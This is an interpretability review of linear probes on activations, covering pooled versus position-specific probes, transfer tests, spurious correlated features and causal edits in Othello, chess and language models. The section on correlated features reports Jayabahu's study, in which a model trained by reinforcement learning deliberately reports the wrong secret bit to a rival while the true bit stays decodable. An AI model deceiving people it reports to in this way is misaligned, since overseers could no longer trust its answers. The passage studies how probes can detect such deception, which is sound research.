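Chess researchers avoid some of these problems by reading activations only at selected tokens. The models that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues studied process game records one character at a time, so many characters fall partway through a move, and some contain little information about the board. The researchers therefore read activations only at the period before each of White's moves, as in "2.Nf3". At these tokens, "mine" always means White's pieces.

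Probing only at periods makes the board easy to decode, but it limits what a pooled probe can show, because every period is the same character with the same player to move. A code that reversed at every move would look stable at the periods, and so would a special format that the network used only there. Karvonen included both players' moves in the earlier study but fitted separate probes for each player, so it did not test for a shared format either.

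*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* probes the tokens that complete moves, on both players' turns. Its probes label pieces as white or black, not as "mine" or "yours". For the networks trained only to predict moves, the best probe was right on 97% of all squares, and on 93% of the squares that held a piece or that it labelled as holding one. If the networks encoded colour only relative to the player to move, the examples from the two turns should largely cancel, as they did in Othello.

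These networks may therefore have an absolute colour code, or two codes that are less than 180° apart. The probe may also predict some colours from a piece's type and square, since a king on g1 is nearly always White's. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report that linear probes for absolute colour failed on the earlier chess models, which used a different notation. Training a probe on White's turns and testing it on Black's would help explain the difference.

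### Scoring the last token or every token

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether a direction from one position works across a whole text. They took activations from three language models on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative reviews. They fitted a direction at the last token, then applied it unchanged to every token of the answer or review and kept the highest score. In a separate test, they averaged the activations and fitted a new direction to the averages. The AUCs on texts they had not used for fitting were:

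| Fact | Model | Last token | Last-token direction, highest score over all tokens | New direction for averaged activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
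| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

Taking the highest score was worse in all six cases. Averaging was slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though none of the gains were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the last-token direction does not transfer to scoring every token. This failure could occur without a change of format, because many tokens come before the words that settle the answer. If the last token gives an AUC of 0.957 and nine other tokens add only independent noise of the same size, taking the highest of the ten scores would lower the AUC to about 0.65, a far bigger loss than any in the table. They also did not fit a direction using each token's activation as a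 separate example, so they did not test a pooled training set.

The blog post *Try training token-level probes* reports a small test of training on pooled positions, using true and false answers and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. A probe trained on all tokens did badly when every token carried the label of the whole answer, because the early tokens give no hint that the answer will be false. A probe trained with a separate label for each token picked out most of the false words. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on averaged activations, although it had only 114 labelled statements for training and the other probe had more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The labelling problem does not arise in a game, where every move has its own correct label.

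### When pooling is the right choice

Pooling gives a probe more data. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) drew 20,000 training examples from 1,000 texts that each listed the contents of 20 boxes. Examples from one text or game are not independent, but the extra data still helps with states that are rare at any single position, such as a knight in a corner.

A pooled probe can also be more robust than one trained at a single position. If the average activation changes between positions, the pooled training data include that change, so training favours weights that are insensitive to it. Pooling would therefore probably reduce the threshold errors of the Sudoku probes.

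Someone building a monitor needs a probe that works wherever the important text appears, whether or not the network keeps state in one format. The best pooling method depends on the task. EleutherAI found that probes on averaged activations generally did better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and generally did worse on another. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, mostly performed about as well as the better of the two.

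Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes on Gemini, which pool positions with learned weights, raised too many alarms on long inputs. They tried using only the highest-scoring token, and also tried taking the highest attention-weighted average over windows of ten tokens.

### Checks on a pooled probe

Researchers who want to learn about format from a pooled probe should first score it at each position separately, because an average can hide low scores at some positions, even with native probes. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) used native probes to test whether a network's activations reveal which rule generated a sequence of 16 tokens. In one network's second attention layer, the AUC was 0.789 at the third token, 0.933 at the fourth and at least 0.974 from the fifth onward. The average over these 14 positions is at least 0.958, well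 above the score at the third token.

The metric also has to suit each token position. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, the probes got worse at identifying pieces as games went on, but their overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty. Weighting occupied squares 2 to 20 times as heavily in training improved piece accuracy only slightly.

A researcher can remove position as a shortcut by making each class equally common at every position. *Shifting Mechanisms* does this by placing the objects in the boxes at random. The rules of a game do not allow random placement, but the researcher can discard or reweight examples to balance the classes. In the example of the square occupied in 20% of early boards and 80% of late boards, a probe that detects only position would drop from 80% to 50% accuracy after balancing.

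Comparing a pooled probe with native probes can reveal that the pooled probe is a compromise between codes. For two perpendicular codes, the pooled probe makes about 13 times as many errors as the native probes, although their accuracies are close (98.3% and 99.9%). The pooled and native probes should have the same number of training examples, because a native probe with too little data can do worse than a pooled one even if the format changes. A change in the noise can also force a compromise, so a gap in accuracy does not prove that the signal's direction changed.

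The most direct check is to test the pooled probe on positions left out of its training. If each position had its own code, perpendicular to the others, the probe would do no better than chance on a new position. If all positions shared a code, the probe would do as well on the new position as on the training positions, apart from any shift in the threshold. AUC within each left-out position is the safer score because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

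The test result depends on which positions the researcher leaves out of training. Suppose a code turns by 30° at every move and the training set contains moves 10 and 12. The pooled direction then lies exactly along the code for move 11, so the probe is 99.9% accurate there and only 99.5% accurate on its training moves. At move 14, where the code is perpendicular to the pooled direction, the probe is no better than chance. Researchers should therefore leave out long blocks, including the beginning or end of the sequence. To detect a code that alternates between players, they should leave out all of one player's turns.

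Parthasarathy and colleagues tested their shared directions on periods not used to find them. The directions also worked while the distractor was visible and in the first half-second after it, but they failed while the target was visible and in the first half-second of the wait that followed. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal cortex may begin to hold the memory only about 800 milliseconds after the target appears, or that their method missed the directions the brain uses from the start.

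## What successful transfer shows, and the tests it still needs

When a frozen probe works at positions it wasn't trained on, one fixed direction separates the values of the state at every tested position. If accuracy transfers as well as AUC, one threshold also works at all of them. The scores alone don't support a stronger conclusion. The probe may rely on something that only correlates with the state, and the network may also store the state in a second format. The network may recompute the state at every token, and it may never use the direction the probe found.

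In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why probes can work even on untrained networks. A wide network with random weights makes many facts linearly decodable, because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation with two hidden variables, linear probes recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. To tell random and trained networks apart, they also predicted the activations from the variables. At 1,024 units, the variables explained 99% of the variance in activations in the best trained network and about 20% in the random one.

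They also tested transfer by training probes to locate people and animals in simple drawings, then applying them to drawings with the same kind of layout in another visual style. On DINOv3, a pretrained image model, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. On a copy with random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

### A correlated feature that is just as stable

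A probe may detect a feature that matches the state on every training example instead of the state itself. If that feature has the same format across positions and layers, the probe transfers perfectly.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a language model finds a secret bit in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either. After reinforcement learning on the game, Gemma-2-9B gave rivals the wrong bit every time. A probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached an AUC of 1.000 for the true bit, so the true bit was still linearly decodable.

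Jayabahu compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that each classified every unseen ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, one probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, so more testing on ally trials would not have exposed the problem.

Sometimes the network itself tracks only a coarser version of the state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, a transformer had to track which of 12 arrangements a series of reshuffles produced. From the 17th to the 100th reshuffle, it identified the correct group of four arrangements 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time, as if it were guessing within the group. A probe for one arrangement that detected only its group would have an AUC of 0.86 at all these positions, which could be mistaken for evidence of a stable but slightly noisy code. Its AUC would be 0.5, or chance, when distinguishing that arrangement from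 the other three in the group.

To test for such a feature, the researcher lists candidates that agree with the state at the training positions. They then find or build sequences where a candidate and the state disagree, and score the frozen probe on only those sequences at every test position. For an Othello disc, one candidate is the colour it had when first placed. That colour differs from the current one only if the disc has flipped an odd number of times, so the researcher scores the probe on those discs. A high AUC there rules the candidate out, while an AUC well below 0.5 suggests that the probe reads the candidate instead of the state.

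### A second copy in another format

A direction that transfers may be only part of how the network encodes the state. For example, frozen probes were 93% accurate on the mixture of a fixed and a changing direction.

To find the changing part, the researcher first estimates the fixed part. At each position, they subtract the average activation for one value of the state from the average for the other. They average these differences over many positions, so the changing parts mostly cancel. They then remove the resulting direction from the activations and train a new native probe at each position. In that mixture, the new probes would be 98.3% accurate. Finally, they test the new probes at other positions without retraining them. If the probes fail there, the network also holds the state in a changing format.

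Removing the direction of a single probe's weights from the activations can mislead in two ways. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation (y, y), which holds the same value twice. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves the second intact, and a retrained probe can read y from there with no loss of accuracy. If the probe has weights (1, 1), removing its direction erases both copies, and the retrained probe fails as if there had been only one.

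The opposite error can occur when a probe cancels noise. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the probe's weights are (1, 2) and the encoding direction is (1, 0). After the weight direction is removed, a retrained probe still reaches 90% accuracy, even though the activation holds the class only once.

Averaging the class differences over positions avoids the second error and makes the first harmless. If two copies both keep their directions across positions, they still disappear together, but both are consistent with a stable format.

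When directions are removed from a network's activations, a retrained probe can still read the state in some networks but not in others. Jiang trained small networks to track the parity of a bit string, the arrangement of three objects or the depth of nested brackets. After one direction was removed, a retrained probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In Othello-GPT, however, a probe retrained after removal reached only chance accuracy.

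### Carried forward or recomputed

A frozen probe gives the same score whether the network copies a state from token to token or recomputes it at each token in the same format. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to edit the state at one token and check whether the edit affects later tokens.

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* reports an experiment on recurrent networks that swapped the relevant components of the state vector between two sequences and then gave both the same further inputs. The later predictions followed the swapped-in state. The state vector is a recurrent network's only record of earlier inputs, but a transformer can still access the original tokens, so the same edit could fail in a transformer even if a probe transfers perfectly.

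Suppose White captures the disc on E5 at move 20 and nobody recaptures it before move 30. The researcher changes the stored colour at move 20, at one layer, and applies frozen probes from deeper layers at moves 21 to 29, because the edit can reach later tokens only through the next layer's attention. If the probes' readings follow the edit, the later tokens depend on the colour stored at move 20. If they don't, the network may have recomputed the colour from the moves. A recent capture helps because no token before move 20 holds the new colour.

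The Othello code changes sign with each move, which provides an extra check. The edit at move 20 changes E5 from "yours" to "mine". At move 21 the other player is to move, so the altered disc should count as "yours". If attention copied the added vector unchanged, the score would move further towards "mine".

The existing Othello edits suggest that the network keeps using information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe again decoded the original colour. That information presumably came from the unedited tokens, which could have supplied either an earlier board or the moves needed to recompute the colour.

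Nanda and colleagues found a hint that Othello-GPT updates a stored board, since it also linearly encodes which discs the latest move captured. When they subtracted the direction for one captured disc, errors in the predicted moves, measured against a board without that capture, fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. The network could use this information to revise the previous board, although the depth limit rules out doing so one move at a time through a whole game.

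A language model that replayed the changes to a box one by one would hold the box's earlier contents in the early layers of the final token. Tang and colleagues tested this and found that earlier contents were no easier to decode there, which suggests that the model combines the relevant changes in parallel.

The effect of an edit also depends on its layer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing the activation at "Dallas" with the one at "Oakland" from a matching question changed the answer when the edit was made at layers up to 24 of 34, but had no effect from layer 25 onward. By then, the necessary information had already reached the last token. A researcher who edited only layer 28 would wrongly conclude that the last token never used the activation at "Dallas".

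### Transplants and their controls

An activation transplant replaces a whole activation with one from another sequence. It needs no probe, but *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that it can carry other content along with the state, as well as information about how far a computation has progressed. An activation transplanted from move 10 to move 40 in Othello would probably bring information about its position in the sequence and the recent moves.

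After a transplant, the network's output should follow from the donor's state combined with the recipient's next input. If the donor's arrangement is e and the recipient's next reshuffle is r, the network should output the result of applying r to e. A changed output alone is not enough, because a transplant that only damages the computation can also change the output, though it would rarely produce this particular result.

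The researcher can also transplant only the activation's component along one direction. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B on a task that required tracking whether a file was locked. At the final token, transplanting the component along the average difference between locked and unlocked cases had about the same effect as transplanting the whole activation. Transplanting components along random directions had no effect.

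Another control is to train copies of the network on shuffled data. One copy trains on data with the tokens shuffled within each sequence, which keeps the same tokens together but destroys their order, and another trains on data with the tokens shuffled across the whole dataset. If transplants work almost as well in the first copy as in the original network, they probably depend on which tokens tend to occur together rather than on a state computed from their order.

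### Readable but unused

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. On four harder versions of the task, linear probes explained 71 to 89% of the variance in depth, the number of open brackets. Removing the probes' depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce the networks' accuracy.

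Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. The networks apparently solved the task by finding the right earlier token, without needing the depth direction where it was removed.

When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the vectors that attention compares, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The same kind of direction had looked useless elsewhere, probably because the probes came from the output of the last layer, after attention had already found the match.

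Jiang argues that removing a probe's direction once doesn't test whether the network needs the fact, because the fact may remain decodable along other directions. The alternative is to remove the direction, train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In the parity and arrangement tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while random removal reduced it by no more than 3.9%.

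By this standard, the bracket study has not shown that depth is unnecessary. Jiang's bracket transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy after a single direction was removed, but its task was to report the depth, while Sharma and colleagues' networks had to predict the next bracket. The two results are compatible if a network relies on depth only when its task requires it. In one of Jiang's runs, the network still solved the parity task after 23 removals had reduced a new probe to chance accuracy, so a decodable fact can be unnecessary at a given layer.

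A network can also use a direction at one token and not at another. Zahedi and colleagues decoded words with a readout that is the same at every token of a layer, much like a frozen probe moved across positions. The readout found "Texas" at "Dallas" and, from about layer 23, at the last token of the question. Swapping in another U.S. state at the city token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 cases. The same swap at the last token produced that capital in at most 8%. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the direction there seems to hold a word the model might say, not the state whose capital it has to find.

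### Editing along the frozen direction

The most direct test is to edit the state at a new position or layer, along the direction the probe learned at the original one, and check whether the output changes to match the edit. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls this response to edits steerability. If an edit raises the encoded height of a mug, the robot should act as if the mug were higher.

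The Othello experiments come closest to this test. Li and colleagues changed one square and compared the network's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves in the prediction and legal moves missing from it. Their edits used nonlinear probes at every layer from the fourth onward and reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with simple addition of the linear probes' "mine", "yours" or "empty" vectors:

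| Linear edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty an occupied square | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Test on positions after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each layer had one set of vectors for the whole game and for both players' turns. The edits removed 96% of the errors in the colour test and 94% after move 30, which is good evidence that the network also uses these directions late in the game. However, the probes had trained on late moves too, and nobody fitted a direction on early moves alone and then used it for late edits. The experiment also didn't test transfer between layers, because each layer had its own probe and the edits needed several layers to work.

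A transfer version could run as follows:

1. Fit directions on moves 10 to 20 and freeze them. Fit native directions on moves 40 to 50 for comparison.
2. At a move between 40 and 50, change one square along the frozen direction. Choose the size of the edit in advance from the native difference between the two classes.
3. Compute the legal moves on the altered board and count the network's errors.
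4. Repeat with the native direction, a random direction of the same length and no edit.

If the frozen edit works about as well as the native one, the later layers still respond to the early direction. If only the native edit works, the frozen probe found information that can be decoded but that those layers mostly don't use. If both fail, the edit may have been made at the wrong layer, so the result is weak evidence about the format. The edit size must stay fixed because a larger edit can compensate for a misaligned direction.

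The Sudoku model still needs the same test.

An edit can also fail because it uses the probe's weights as its direction. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages differ by 3 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Moving an activation along the weights (1, 2) far enough to change the probe's score from one class average to the other shifts the first coordinate by only 0.6, so a component that uses that coordinate would receive a fifth of the intended change. The difference between the class averages is a safer direction for edits.

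Zahedi and colleagues found a practical version of this problem. For each word, they compared the direction that the output layer uses (the output direction) with one that estimates how a change at an earlier layer affects later predictions (the estimated direction). At layer 20, the estimated direction successfully replaced a country in a question about capitals in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the output direction. The output direction could make the last token produce a chosen answer from layer 7, but the estimated direction could do so only from layer 28.

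The probe's own score can't measure success. In Tiwari and colleagues' study of Gemma, removing components that mattered only to the probe shifted its readout almost five times as much as removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model, but changed far fewer of the model's answers. Even a correct output isn't conclusive, because Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit produced the expected behaviour through a parallel pathway that was normally inactive. Smaller edits that keep activations within their usual range should reduce that risk.

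### What a probe proves

Nanda and colleagues see the Othello results as evidence that linear probes can explain and control a network, and expect this to hold for larger language models. Kutluozen and colleagues consider probe accuracy neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

Nanda and colleagues ask whether a direction matches the way the network uses a fact, while Kutluozen and colleagues' strictest definition requires the probed facts to account for most of the variance in the activations. A network can meet the first standard without the second. Zahedi and colleagues' country swaps changed activations by only 1 to 5% of their length but redirected most of the answers. To test for a stable state format, it therefore seems more relevant to check that the network uses a direction at several positions than that the direction explains a large share of the variance.

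Kutluozen and colleagues predict that directions that fail their tests will control a network in familiar situations but work less well in new combinations. Li and colleagues' edits worked on boards that no legal game can reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06, but those edits used nonlinear probes. Repeating the edits late in the game, with linear directions fitted only on early moves, would test both this prediction and whether the network keeps the same format throughout.
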